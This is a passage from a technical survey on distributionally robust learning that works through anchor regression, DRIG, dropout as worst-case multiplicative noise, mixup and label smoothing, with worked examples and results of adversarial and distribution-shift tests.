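Risk extrapolation, by Krueger and colleagues, penalizes the variance of the losses across training environments, such as hospitals or regions. The derivation above suggests that this defends against reweighting the environments, with negative weights allowed. The standard-deviation formula is then exact at every radius. Negative weights don't describe a real mixture of the environments, but they can extend a trend. If the loss is 1 in one environment and 2 in another, weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give a loss of 2.5, as in an imagined environment half a step beyond the second. A penalty of β times the variance corresponds to a radius of 2βs, where s is the standard deviation of the fitted model's losses across environments, so the radius depends on the data, as it does in ridge regression.

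All these methods compare total losses. Londschien (2026) objects in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* that a high loss may reflect noise instead of a shift. In a regression, the average squared error in an environment is the square of the mean residual plus the variance of the residuals. If hospital A has a mean residual of 0 and a variance of 9, its loss is 9. If hospital B has a mean residual of 2 and a variance of 1, its loss is 5. Group DRO would concentrate on A, even though the model is systematically wrong only at B.

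### Anchor regression

Anchor regression penalizes the systematic part on its own. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, assume that the training data record some outside source of variation, the anchor, such as the hospital or the date. Nothing in the model may influence the anchor, and the user doesn't need to know it when making predictions. With separate environments e of relative size w_e, the method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

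Σ_e w_e × (variance of the residuals in e) + γ Σ_e w_e × (mean residual in e)²

For a numerical anchor, the second term contains the part of the residual that a linear regression on the anchor explains, and the first contains the rest.

The uncertainty set consists of shifts in the directions in which the anchor has already moved the data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume a linear system in which the inputs X, the target Y and any hidden variables depend on one another, on noise ε with mean zero, and on a push MA from the anchor A. The matrix M determines which variables the anchor pushes and how hard. At test time, a new push v replaces MA. The proof then takes four steps:

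1. Solving the linear system gives the residual Y − b·X as c·ε + c·MA, where the numbers c depend on b. The anchor explains c·MA, and c·ε is the rest.
2. After the shift, the residual is c·ε + c·v. The noise has mean zero and is independent of v, so the expected squared error is E[(c·ε)²] + (c·v)².
3. The opponent may choose any v that satisfies (c·v)² ≤ γE[(c·MA)²] for every possible c. In every direction, then, the squared shift is at most γ times the average squared shift in training. For any given c, some permitted v reaches the limit.
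4. The worst-case squared error is therefore E[(c·ε)²] + γE[(c·MA)²], which is the anchor regression objective.

This equality holds for every b and every γ, so it is an exact equivalence, but unlike the results for ridge and lasso, it depends on an assumption about how the data arise. The guarantee can fail if the system is not linear or if the noise changes along with the shift. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) describes the set as the result of bounded interventions that give the anchor new values.

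### What the penalty weight means

At γ = 1, the two parts of the objective add up to the squared error, so anchor regression is ordinary least squares. Least squares therefore already protects against shifts of the typical size in the training data. Protecting against shifts three times as large requires γ = 9, because the size of the shifts covered grows with √γ.

At γ = 0, the method ignores all variation that the anchor explains (statisticians call this partialling out the anchor), and the model has no protection against shifts. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches two-stage least squares, the standard estimator in instrumental-variables regression. If the anchor affects the target only through the inputs and is unrelated to hidden causes, the coefficients in this limit are the causal effects of the inputs.

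Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden variable H that affects both the input and the target:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise

The anchor is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1, but X also carries information about H, so a larger coefficient predicts better on the training population. Minimizing the objective gives b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ). The last three columns give the mean squared error when a constant shift replaces the anchor.

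| γ | Coefficient | Largest shift covered | Error at shift 0 | Error at shift 1.8 | Error at shift 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 2.24 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| ∞ | 1 | any | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient is the only one whose error never rises as the shift grows, but it has the highest error when there is no shift. This protection is also limited to shifts in X. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues let the anchor move the hidden variable instead, the causal coefficient did worse than least squares and anchor regression at every shift size.

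One test of anchor regression used 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., predicted from temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the date as the anchor. The two years of data were split into five consecutive blocks, four for training and the fifth for testing. On bad days, measured by the 90th percentile of the daily squared error, anchor regression with γ of about 2 had 10% lower error than least squares. The best γ for the 5th percentile was about 0.35, so protecting against bad days reduced accuracy somewhat on good ones. Both values of γ were chosen on the same held-out blocks used to measure the error, so the gain is probably a little larger than a user should expect.

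If all the variables are normally distributed, a formula gives the γ for the percentile the user cares about. For the 90th percentile, γ is 2.71, not far from the best value in the test. Rothenhäusler and colleagues still recommend cross-validation in which no anchor value appears in both the training and the test part. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) suggests leaving out one environment at a time and choosing the γ with the best worst-case result. Both methods require future shifts to resemble those between the training environments.

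Small environments limit the size of the shifts a penalty can protect against. Londschien calculates that if the environments are equally large, noise in the estimated mean residuals caps the effective penalty weight at about the number of examples per environment. With 10 examples from each hospital, even a very large γ acts like a weight of about 10, which protects against shifts only up to about three times the typical size.

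### Changes in spread and rare shifts

Anchor regression responds only to changes in the mean. If a feature fluctuates more in one environment but has the same average, the mean residual doesn't move and there is nothing to penalize. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the method to such cases with distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), which minimizes

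lowest environment loss + γ × (average environment loss − lowest environment loss)

Shen and colleagues assume that one reference environment has the weakest disturbances in every direction. At γ = 0, DRIG is least squares on that environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on all the data. If only the means differ between environments, DRIG is the same as anchor regression. If the variances differ too, DRIG protects against shifts in strictly more directions than anchor regression does. Shen and colleagues contrast DRIG with methods that use a divergence ball, which needs a large radius to include one distant environment and then also covers many distributions that are unlikely to occur.

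The set also takes its shape from the average squared shift, which can describe rare shifts badly. In an example from Londschien, 90% of the training data have shifts of ±1 in one direction and 10% have shifts of ±3 in another. The average squared shift is 0.9 in both directions, so the set is a circle. Covering the rare shifts requires γ = 10, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first direction, where the training shifts never exceed 1.

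Londschien's alternative replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their average over the worst fraction α of the data, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With α = 0.1, a penalty weight of 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts. The equivalence with worst-case loss is again exact under the linear model. When α is no larger than the share of the smallest environment, the set of shifts covered at γ = 1 is the smallest convex region that contains every training shift and its mirror image.

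Londschien trained this version on about 6 million New York taxi trips from July 2019, with 261 pickup zones as environments, and tested it on trips from April 2020, early in the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones, with little change in the average error, for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, although the proof covers only the linear case. A smaller α makes the estimates noisier, and if the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one, plain anchor regression is the better choice.

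### Shifts in a new direction

However large γ is, the set contains only directions in which the anchor moved the training data. A hospital that changes its laboratory equipment may shift a measurement that was stable at every training hospital. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies this case in a linear model where the environments shift only the inputs. Because no training environment shifted the data in the new direction, we can't tell from the training data how much of the measurement's association with the target is causal and how much comes from hidden variables.

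Suppose the unknown part of the causal coefficients has norm at most C, and the model's own coefficients in the new directions have norm k. A new shift of size t can then add up to

t²(C + k)²

to the squared error. With C = 1, k = 0.5 and t = 2, this is 9. If the model ignored the new direction, it would be 4, and no model can guarantee less. Neither least squares nor anchor regression generally sets k to zero. When the whole shift is new, their worst-case errors grow at the same rate, so the anchor penalty gives no real advantage.

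Kostin and colleagues minimize the worst-case error directly. Their objective adds t²(C + k)² to the anchor regression objective, a term that penalizes the norm of the coefficients in the unseen directions only. The solution still uses those directions somewhat when the new shifts are small, but drops them when the shifts are large. The user must supply both C and t, since the training data contain no information about either.

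The methods were also tested on gene-expression data, in 28 prediction problems with three input genes each. The training data included cells with one of the three genes knocked out. When the test cells had the same gene knocked out, anchor regression and DRIG did best. As the share of test cells with a different gene knocked out grew, both fell further behind the method that allows for unseen directions.

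## Input noise, dropout and mixup

Some training methods alter the training examples at random instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Averaging over the random changes often produces a penalty anyway. Dropout deletes features at random, and these random deletions are also the worst changes that one kind of opponent could choose.

### Gaussian noise and ridge regression

Suppose that training a linear model adds fresh noise ε to every input, with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each feature. A residual r = y − w·x becomes r − w·ε, and its square is

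r² − 2r(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does, and the last term averages to σ²‖w‖₂². Therefore

average squared error with noise = squared error + σ²‖w‖₂²

For a linear model with squared loss, averaging the loss over zero-mean input noise with standard deviation σ gives exactly the ridge regression objective, for every weight vector w and every σ. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, as long as its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Hanselle and colleagues build on this result to compare robust methods.

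The worst-case derivation of ridge gave an unsquared loss, and squaring it left an extra term that multiplied the residuals by the coefficients. Random noise adds no such term because it is uncorrelated with the residuals, so it matches the squared objective that most software minimizes. The size of the noise is σ = √(α/n), where α is the ridge weight and n is the number of examples, regardless of the fitted model. With 10,000 examples and α = 100, σ is 0.1.

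As in the earlier examples, random changes to the input do much less harm than worst-case changes of similar size. For a linear model with weights (3, 4) and a residual of 3, adding independent zero-mean noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each feature raises the average squared error from 9 to 9.25. A worst-case change with the same root-mean-square length, about 0.14, raises it to 13.7.

Bertsimas and Ma (2024), in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, average the squared loss over an entire uncertainty set instead of taking its maximum. For the symmetric sets they study, the result is again exactly ridge regression. If every entry of a table with n examples and k features may move by up to ρ, the ridge weight is nρ²/3. For a Frobenius ball of radius ρ, a direct calculation gives nρ²/(nk + 2). (Their printed value, 1/k, leaves out the radius.)

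Averaging the loss over a set of perturbations can give a very different penalty from maximizing it over the same set. With 10,000 examples, 10 features, residuals of size 1, coefficients of norm 1 and a Frobenius radius of 1, averaging corresponds to a ridge weight of 0.1 and maximizing to a weight of 100.

If the set is not symmetric, as with an instrument that only reads too high, the errors no longer average to zero and the exact match with ridge fails. This matters less in a model with an unpenalized intercept, because the intercept absorbs any average error that all examples share.

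Bertsimas and Ma compared the two approaches on ten public regression datasets, to which they added random perturbations from the sets. The averaged version had 0.4% to 0.9% lower test error on average. This gain is small, and the test favours averaging because the perturbations were random rather than chosen to do harm. The two objectives produce largely the same family of models, so the difference probably reflects how each method's penalty weight was set.

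For neural networks, Bertsimas and Ma credit the link between noise and ridge-type penalties to a 1995 paper by Bishop. The link is approximate in this case and holds only when the noise is small. The penalty is roughly σ² times the squared gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, plus a curvature term that is small when the model fits well.

### Dropout as the worst multiplicative noise

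Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability δ and divides the surviving features by 1 − δ, which keeps their average values unchanged. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, prove that this is the best response to an opponent who multiplies feature j by random noise ξⱼ. The opponent may choose any distribution for each ξⱼ, provided that

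- ξⱼ lies between 0 and 1/(1 − δ),
- ξⱼ has mean 1, and
- the ξⱼ are independent of one another and of the data.

The theorem covers generalized linear models, a family that includes linear, logistic and Poisson regression. For every choice of weights, the noise that maximizes the average loss is dropout noise:

ξⱼ = 0 with probability δ, and ξⱼ = 1/(1 − δ) with probability 1 − δ

Training with dropout is therefore exactly equivalent to min-max training against this opponent. The theorem also holds if each feature has its own δⱼ.

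The proof relies on convexity. In these models the loss is a convex function of the score, and the score is linear in each ξⱼ. If we fix the example and all the other noise values, the loss is a convex function f of ξⱼ, so it never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two endpoints. Any permitted noise has mean 1, so its average loss is at most the height of that line at 1:

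δ f(0) + (1 − δ) f(1/(1 − δ))

Dropout noise takes only the two endpoint values, so it reaches this limit. If we switch the features to dropout noise one at a time, no switch lowers the average loss, and by the end every feature has dropout noise.

Suppose one feature gives a correctly labelled example a score of 3 under the logistic loss. With δ = 0.5, the noise must lie between 0 and 2.

| Noise on the feature | Possible scores | Average loss |
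|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 1.5 or 4.5 | 0.106 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | 0 to 6 | 0.137 |
| Dropout: 0 or 2, equally likely | 0 or 6 | 0.348 |

Removing the feature raises the loss far more than doubling it lowers the loss, so the opponent gains by spreading the noise as widely as the limits allow.

The proof treats each example separately, so the opponent would gain nothing by choosing different noise for different examples, as long as the three conditions still held for each one. The order of play doesn't matter either. Blanchet and colleagues show that the dropout-trained model and dropout noise form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. The model's loss is therefore at most its training loss under dropout for any population that permitted noise could produce from the training data.

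### The penalty in linear regression

For squared error, only the variance of the noise matters. Dropout noise has an average square of 1/(1 − δ), so its variance is

1/(1 − δ) − 1 = δ/(1 − δ)

The noise changes the score by Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ(ξⱼ − 1). This has mean zero, and because the ξⱼ are independent, its variance is the sum of the separate variances. Averaging over the training set gives

mean squared error + δ/(1 − δ) × Σⱼ wⱼ² × (mean square of feature j)

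The factor is 0.11 for δ = 0.1, 1 for δ = 0.5 and 9 for δ = 0.9. Unlike ordinary ridge, this penalty doesn't depend on the units of measurement. If someone records a length in centimetres instead of metres, the feature's mean square grows by a factor of 10,000, the squared coefficient shrinks by the same factor, and the predictions stay the same.

Ridge suits measurement errors of a fixed size, while dropout suits errors proportional to the measurement. A yes-or-no feature that equals 1 in 1% of the examples has a mean square of 0.01, so dropout barely penalizes its coefficient, and the model can rely heavily on the feature when it appears.

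### Features that fail permanently or together

The mean-1 condition excludes some common failures, such as a permanently broken sensor, whose ξⱼ is always 0. For example, a model with weights (3, 4) predicts the target of 7 perfectly for the input (1, 1). With δ = 0.1, dropout gives an average squared error of 25/9, or about 2.8. If the second feature is always missing, the squared error is 16.

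Even a sensor that fails 10% of the time falls outside the set if its other readings are unchanged, because the average multiplier is 0.9 rather than 1. A user who knows the failure rate can correct this by dividing the working readings by 0.9, as dropout does in training. The set then includes the resulting noise for any δ of at least 0.1.

The variance of a score also depends on whether its features fail independently. Suppose ten features each contribute 0.5 to a score and each fails with probability δ = 0.1. If they fail independently, the variance is 10 × 0.25/9, or 0.28. If they fail together, for example because they all come from one blood sample, it is 5²/9, or 2.8. In general, k features with equal contributions cause k times as much variance when they fail together as when they fail independently.

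Ordinary dropout encourages a model to spread its weight over copies of the same feature, because dividing a coefficient equally between two copies halves the penalty. This is sensible if the copies fail separately, but it gives no protection if they share a cause of failure. Dropping the whole group at once corrects this. The theorem still applies, because the loss is also convex in a multiplier that the group shares.

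Globerson and Roweis (2006) proposed a harsher adversary that deletes from each example the K features whose removal increases the loss most. This perturbation set has no mean-1 condition, so it includes permanent failures. It also includes joint failures of up to K features. Suppose two classifiers both give a positive example a score of 4, one from a single feature and the other from four features that contribute 1 each. If the adversary deletes one feature, the hinge loss is 1 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. Under dropout with δ = 0.25, the average losses are 0.25 and 0.004. Both methods favour the second classifier, but only worst-case deletion counts the full loss from deleting the first classifier's single feature.

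### Choosing the dropout rate

With a fixed δ, dropout generally doesn't recover the coefficients that ordinary training would find from unlimited data. Blanchet and colleagues therefore suggest δ = c/√n, with c chosen so that the training loss under dropout exceeds the population loss with a given probability. They tested this in simulated linear regressions with 10 features and 1,000 examples. With targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, the training loss exceeded the population loss in 77%, 88% and 94% of runs, compared with 52% for cross-validation and 40% for ordinary least squares.

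The rule guards against an overoptimistic estimate of the loss. It doesn't guard against a known rate of sensor failure, because its δ shrinks as the data grows, like the Wasserstein radii based on sample size. In another of their simulations, the rule gives a δ of about 0.26 with 50 examples, but it would give 0.026 with 5,000 examples from the same population.

### Dropout inside neural networks

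Practitioners mostly apply dropout to the hidden units of neural networks. Blanchet and colleagues extend their theorem to a network with one hidden layer whose output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Noise on those units changes the output linearly, so the loss is still convex in the noise and dropout is still the worst-case noise. The same argument covers the last hidden layer of a deeper network.

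This result does not cover the inputs or the earlier layers, because the output is a nonlinear function of them. If a network is right at both endpoints of the noise but wrong in between, milder noise does more harm than dropout. For noise on the inputs, Blanchet and colleagues offer only a heuristic argument, which assumes squared error and noise that almost always stays close to 1.

Even where the theorem holds, it assumes an adversary that interferes with hidden units one at a time. Altering an input changes many hidden units at once and in related ways, so the guarantee is little evidence of robustness to changed inputs.

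Dropout can also make a network's estimates worse. Blanchet and colleagues cite experiments by Farrell and colleagues, who used deep networks for statistical inference. Networks trained with dropout gave more biased estimates and wider confidence intervals than networks trained without regularization.

### Mixup

Mixup trains on blends of two examples. It draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and uses

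x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

In mixup, a blend of a cat picture and a dog picture might have the label "70% cat, 30% dog". The mixing weight λ usually comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform when α = 1.

In linear least squares, this has no effect on the trained model. The residual of a blend is the same blend of the two residuals. Writing c for the average of λ(1 − λ), Hanselle and colleagues calculate that

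mixup loss = (1 − 2c) × mean squared error + 2c × (mean residual)²

If the model has an intercept, the least-squares solution has a mean residual of zero, so it minimizes both terms of the mixup loss at once. With uniform λ, c is 1/6 and the loss at the solution falls by a third, but the coefficients don't change. Mixup therefore adds no protection against any perturbation here. It can still strengthen another regularizer. If training adds Gaussian noise to the blended inputs, mixup multiplies the effective ridge weight by 1/(1 − 2c), which is 1.5 for uniform λ.

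The result depends on both the squared loss and the linear model. For logistic regression, Hanselle and colleagues give a counterexample with four data points at x = −1, one of them positive, and four at x = 1, three of them positive. Ordinary training matches these frequencies with a slope of log 3, about 1.099. Blending inputs −1 and 1 produces average labels on a straight line between 1/4 and 3/4, but the logistic curve bends away from that line. The best slope under mixup with uniform λ is about 1.087, which is about 1% lower.

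Their other counterexample also uses the squared loss, with the model b + wx². A curve of this form fits the three points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) exactly. An equal blend of the outer two has input 0 and label 1, but the middle point has label 0 at the same input, so training with mixup produces a different curve.

### What the theory proves about attacks

*How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) connects mixup to adversarial training, starting by rewriting the mixup loss. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss on a blended label is a weighted average of the losses on the two original labels. Regrouping these terms gives a loss in which every example keeps its own label and its input moves part of the way towards a randomly chosen training input. With uniform λ, the input moves a third of the way on average.

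If the data are centred at zero, the average move is a third of the way to the origin. A linear classifier without an intercept has its decision boundary through the origin, so this move reduces each example's distance from the boundary by a third. To first order, it raises the loss of a correctly classified example as much as an l2 attack whose radius is a third of the example's original distance from the boundary.

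Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this that includes second-order terms. It applies to the logistic loss and to models that classify every training example correctly. The approximate mixup loss is then at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss, with an l2 radius for example i of

(average of 1 − λ) × |cos(w, xᵢ)| × (length of the shortest training input)

where the average is over the rewritten λ, so it is 1/3 for the uniform case. The same bound holds for networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms, with the gradient of the network's output in place of w.

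The bound relates second-order approximations of the two losses, not the losses themselves. Mixup moves inputs a long way, so the approximation could be poor, although it was close to the true mixup loss in tests on a small two-dimensional dataset. The radius also depends on the trained weights, so nobody can set it in advance. In an experiment with a small network and 100 random points, the smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training, and several points had cosines above 0.8. For inputs of length 3, cosines of 0.06 and 0.8 give radii of 0.06 and 0.8.

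For a linear classifier, the guarantee covers only changes too small to alter the predicted label of a correctly classified example. An input's distance from the boundary is its length times the cosine, and the radius is at most a third of that distance for uniform λ and at most half for any α. The theorem limits how much the loss can rise under these changes, but it doesn't enlarge the set of changes that leave the label intact.

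### Tests under attack

Zhang and colleagues claim robustness only to small attacks, mainly those that take a single step. The standard single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every input value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and usually finds more harmful changes.

*Manifold Mixup* (2018) introduced a variant of mixup that blends hidden activations, which raised accuracy under FGSM but brought no significant improvement under PGD. In one test, accuracy under FGSM was 36% with ordinary training, 56% with training against seven-step PGD, 72% with mixup and 78% with manifold mixup. The paper's explanation is that blending covers only the directions between training examples, while an attacker can use any direction. It also warns of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient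 less useful to the attacker without removing the harmful inputs. Both forms of mixup scored higher under FGSM than the network trained on the stronger PGD attack, which is a reason to suspect masking.

Results against single-step attacks can also be poor. In *Puzzle Mix* (2020), a network trained with another variant misclassified 92.7% of images under FGSM on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. *Region Mixup* (2024) still tests only FGSM, on the grounds that PGD is so strong that any gains have little practical relevance.

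Combining mixup with adversarial training raises accuracy on unaltered images, and early tests with 20-step attacks showed no loss of robustness. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) repeated the tests with more steps. The accuracy of the larger of two networks fell from 45.0% under 10 steps to 36.4% under 1,000. With the paper's own method, which varies the attack radius between examples, it fell only from 48.5% to 46.5%. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), which studied CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, concluded that adding mixup directly to adversarial training cannot improve robustness.

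### Tests under ordinary shifts

Noise and mixup do better against changes that nobody designed to cause errors. Hanselle and colleagues trained an image classifier on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression. They also studied a reward model, which predicts which of two chatbot responses people prefer. They trained it on judgments of helpfulness and tested it on judgments of harmlessness. The table gives error rates. Random guessing would give the reward model an error rate of 50%.

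| Training method | Images, tuned on clean images | Images, tuned on other corruptions | Reward model, tuned on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 25.1% | 49.0% |
| Gaussian input noise | 25.0% | 22.4% | 38.8% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial, l2 radius | 19.5% | 16.7% | 40.1% |

On images, adversarial training helped most, even though no attacker chose the corruptions. Noise barely helped when its strength was tuned on clean images, but it cut the error by 2.7 points when the tuning data contained other corruptions. For the reward model, noise did best. That model's input is a fixed list of 1,024 numbers that an existing language model produces for each conversation, so the noise altered those numbers and not the text. When the settings were tuned on harmlessness judgments instead, mixup's error fell to 40.0%, close to the 38.6% for noise and 39.6% for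 adversarial training, so much of mixup's apparent weakness on this task came from tuning it on unsuitable data.

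## Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training labels and leaves the inputs unchanged. A classifier with K classes gives each input K scores z₁, …, z_K, which the softmax function turns into probabilities p₁, …, p_K that sum to 1. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, where q is the target. In ordinary training the target is a hard label, with all its probability on the observed class. Label smoothing moves a share α of this probability to the other classes, divided equally among them. With three classes and α = 0.1, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

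Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in 2015 to curb overconfident predictions. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that leading models still spread the smoothed probability evenly across classes because this is simple, although newer variants adjust the spread during training or between regions of the data.

Definitions of α differ slightly. *probly* (2026) spreads α over all K classes, including the observed one, so with the α = 0.1 used in its benchmark, the observed class keeps a probability of 0.933 in the three-class case. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert and Dohmatob, 2019) spreads α over the other K − 1 classes, so the observed class loses exactly α.

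### The worst label in the set

Goibert and Dohmatob treat smoothing as a choice from an uncertainty set. For an example with observed class y, the set contains every target q that keeps at least 1 − α of the probability on y:

q_y ≥ 1 − α

The opponent can put the rest anywhere. Every example has its own allowance, unlike the label-flip price in a Wasserstein ball, which makes all the examples draw on one budget. Finding the worst target takes three steps:

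1. Cross-entropy is linear in q, so each unit of probability on class k costs −log pₖ, whatever the rest of the target looks like.
2. The opponent must leave 1 − α on y. It puts the spare α on the most expensive class, which is the one with the lowest probability and therefore the lowest score.
3. Under the softmax, log p_y − log pₖ equals z_y − zₖ. Moving α from y to class k therefore raises the loss by α(z_y − zₖ).

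The result is

worst-case loss = −log p_y + α(z_y − lowest score)

This is an exact equivalence, for every example and every value of the parameters. Training against the label opponent is the same as penalizing the gap between the observed class's score and the lowest score. If the observed class itself has the lowest score, the gap is zero and the opponent leaves the hard label alone. (A summary table in the paper prints the penalty with its sign reversed, which would reward large gaps.)

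Standard label smoothing penalizes the average log-probability gap between the observed class and the others, rather than the largest gap. Its target belongs to the set, so its loss never exceeds the worst case. Suppose the model predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the first class is observed, and α = 0.1. The two gaps are log(0.90/0.08) = 2.42 and log(0.90/0.02) = 3.81, and their average is 3.11.

| Method | Target | Loss |
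|---|---|---|
| Hard label | (1, 0, 0) | 0.105 |
| Even smoothing | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.417 |
| Worst label | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.486 |
| Label relaxation | the best target in the set | 0 |

Uniform label smoothing is the label counterpart of input noise. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, describe it as equivalent to adding symmetric noise to the labels. The smoothed loss is exactly the average loss when each label has probability α of changing to another class picked at random.

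The even and worst targets give different losses only when the model gives the wrong classes unequal probabilities. A model that could output any probabilities would minimize both losses at (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), because making the wrong classes equally likely is the best defence against an opponent who picks the least likely class. Real models can't output these probabilities for every example, so the two methods can produce different classifiers.

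With two classes, only one class is wrong. If s is the score of the observed class minus that of the other, uniform smoothing has the loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + αs, while the worst case is log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + α·max(s, 0). The two losses are equal on every correctly classified example. At s = −2 and α = 0.1, where the model is wrong, the hard-label loss and the worst case are both 2.13, but uniform smoothing lowers the loss to 1.93 because it moves some of the target towards the model's wrong answer.

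Goibert and Dohmatob propose two more targets. Boltzmann smoothing gives more of α to classes with lower scores, and its temperature can be set anywhere between giving all of α to the lowest-scoring class and spreading it evenly. Second-best smoothing gives all of α to the highest-scoring wrong class. Its loss in the example is 0.347, lower than for either of the other smoothed targets.

### Label relaxation and the best case

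Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021), in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*, object that smoothing penalizes a model for assigning too high a probability to the correct class. With α = 0.1, a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a smoothed loss of 0.479, while the less confident (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has 0.394. For an easy example, the first prediction may well be closer to the true class probabilities.

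Their alternative, label relaxation, keeps the same set of targets but compares each prediction with the closest one. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that target and the prediction. It is zero if the prediction gives the observed class a probability of at least 0.9, and 0.226 if it gives that class only 0.6. The model may still make extreme predictions, but the loss no longer pushes it towards them. In image experiments, relaxation matched smoothing in accuracy and was better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies.

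The zero in the table depends on using the KL divergence, which subtracts the target's entropy. Under plain cross-entropy, the most favourable target for this prediction would be the hard label, with a loss of 0.105. Hanselle and colleagues classify relaxation as optimistic and using the worst label as pessimistic. Relaxation is thus a min-min method, and a low relaxed loss does not guarantee a low loss for the other labels in the set.

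### Score gaps and changed inputs

Does protection against changed labels also protect against changed inputs? To make a classifier err, an attacker has to close the gap between the correct class and some other class k. How large a change this takes depends on the gap and on how fast the gap shrinks as the input moves. To first order, an l-infinity attack of radius ε succeeds if

ε ≥ (z_y − zₖ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zₖ‖₁

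where the gradients are with respect to the input. Goibert and Dohmatob argue that smoothing reduces the denominator and so makes attacks harder. Their version of the condition, however, has 1 in the numerator where the inequality they start from gives a gap, and smoothing reduces the gap too. Dividing all the scores by ten leaves the ratio unchanged.

In least-squares classification, label smoothing only rescales the model. With labels of +1 and −1, spreading a fraction α of each label evenly over both classes turns the targets into 1 − α and −(1 − α). Hanselle and colleagues show that the best coefficients and intercept are then the ordinary ones multiplied by 1 − α. The model's decisions stay the same, and an attacker needs the same perturbation as before to change them. If training also adds Gaussian noise to the inputs, smoothing only rescales the noise-trained model.

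Label smoothing changes the logistic regression solution by more than a scale factor, and can make it less robust to l2 changes because it pulls all the scores for the correct class towards one value instead of maximizing the margin. Suppose a classifier without an intercept is trained on positive examples at (1, 0) and (3, 1) and negative examples at (−1, 0) and (−3, −1). Ordinary gradient descent approaches the direction (1, 0), whose boundary is at a distance of 1 from the nearest example. With α = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when the score for the correct class is log 9, about 2.2, and rises again beyond it. The weights (2.2, −4.4) give all four examples this score and therefore minimize the loss, but their boundary is only 0.45 from the nearest example. The worst-label version has the same solution.

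Smoothing can also make a classifier more robust to input attacks. Goibert and Dohmatob simulated two classes whose means were farther apart on some features than on others. The most accurate classifier weighted all the features equally. Worst-label smoothing gave more weight to the features with the larger separation, which are harder for an l-infinity attacker to overturn. It improved accuracy under attack with little loss on unaltered inputs. Whether smoothing helps against input attacks therefore depends on the data and cannot be predicted from the label uncertainty set.

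### Weak and strong attacks

Goibert and Dohmatob also attacked trained networks. The table shows accuracy for LeNet, a small convolutional network, with α = 0.1. BIM takes repeated gradient steps within a fixed radius, measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have no preset radius and search for a small change that causes an error.

| Data and attack | Ordinary | Even smoothing | Worst label | Adversarial training |
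|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, BIM at 0.2 | 11.4% | 70.0% | 61.4% | 94.0% |
| Handwritten digits, DeepFool | 5.0% | 18.3% | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| Handwritten digits, Carlini–Wagner | 2.6% | 4.6% | 4.2% | 44.2% |
| House numbers, BIM at 0.05 | 11.7% | 42.1% | 40.8% | 41.9% |
| House numbers, DeepFool | 3.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The gains under BIM are large but mostly disappear under Carlini–Wagner. The last row contradicts the paper's claim that smoothing always beats ordinary training. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that more Carlini–Wagner iterations would have broken the house-number models and a larger network trained on CIFAR-10.

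Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested label smoothing against stronger attacks in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 and allowed l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Smoothing had a marked effect under PGD only when the smoothing factor α was above 0.3. The effect peaked at α = 0.9, which they used in their later experiments. They spread α evenly over all ten classes, so at 0.9 the observed class keeps 0.19 of the target and each of the others gets 0.09.

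| Attack | Smoothed network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| One step (FGSM) | 67.2% | 56.9% |
| 20 steps (PGD) | 74.8% | 51.2% |
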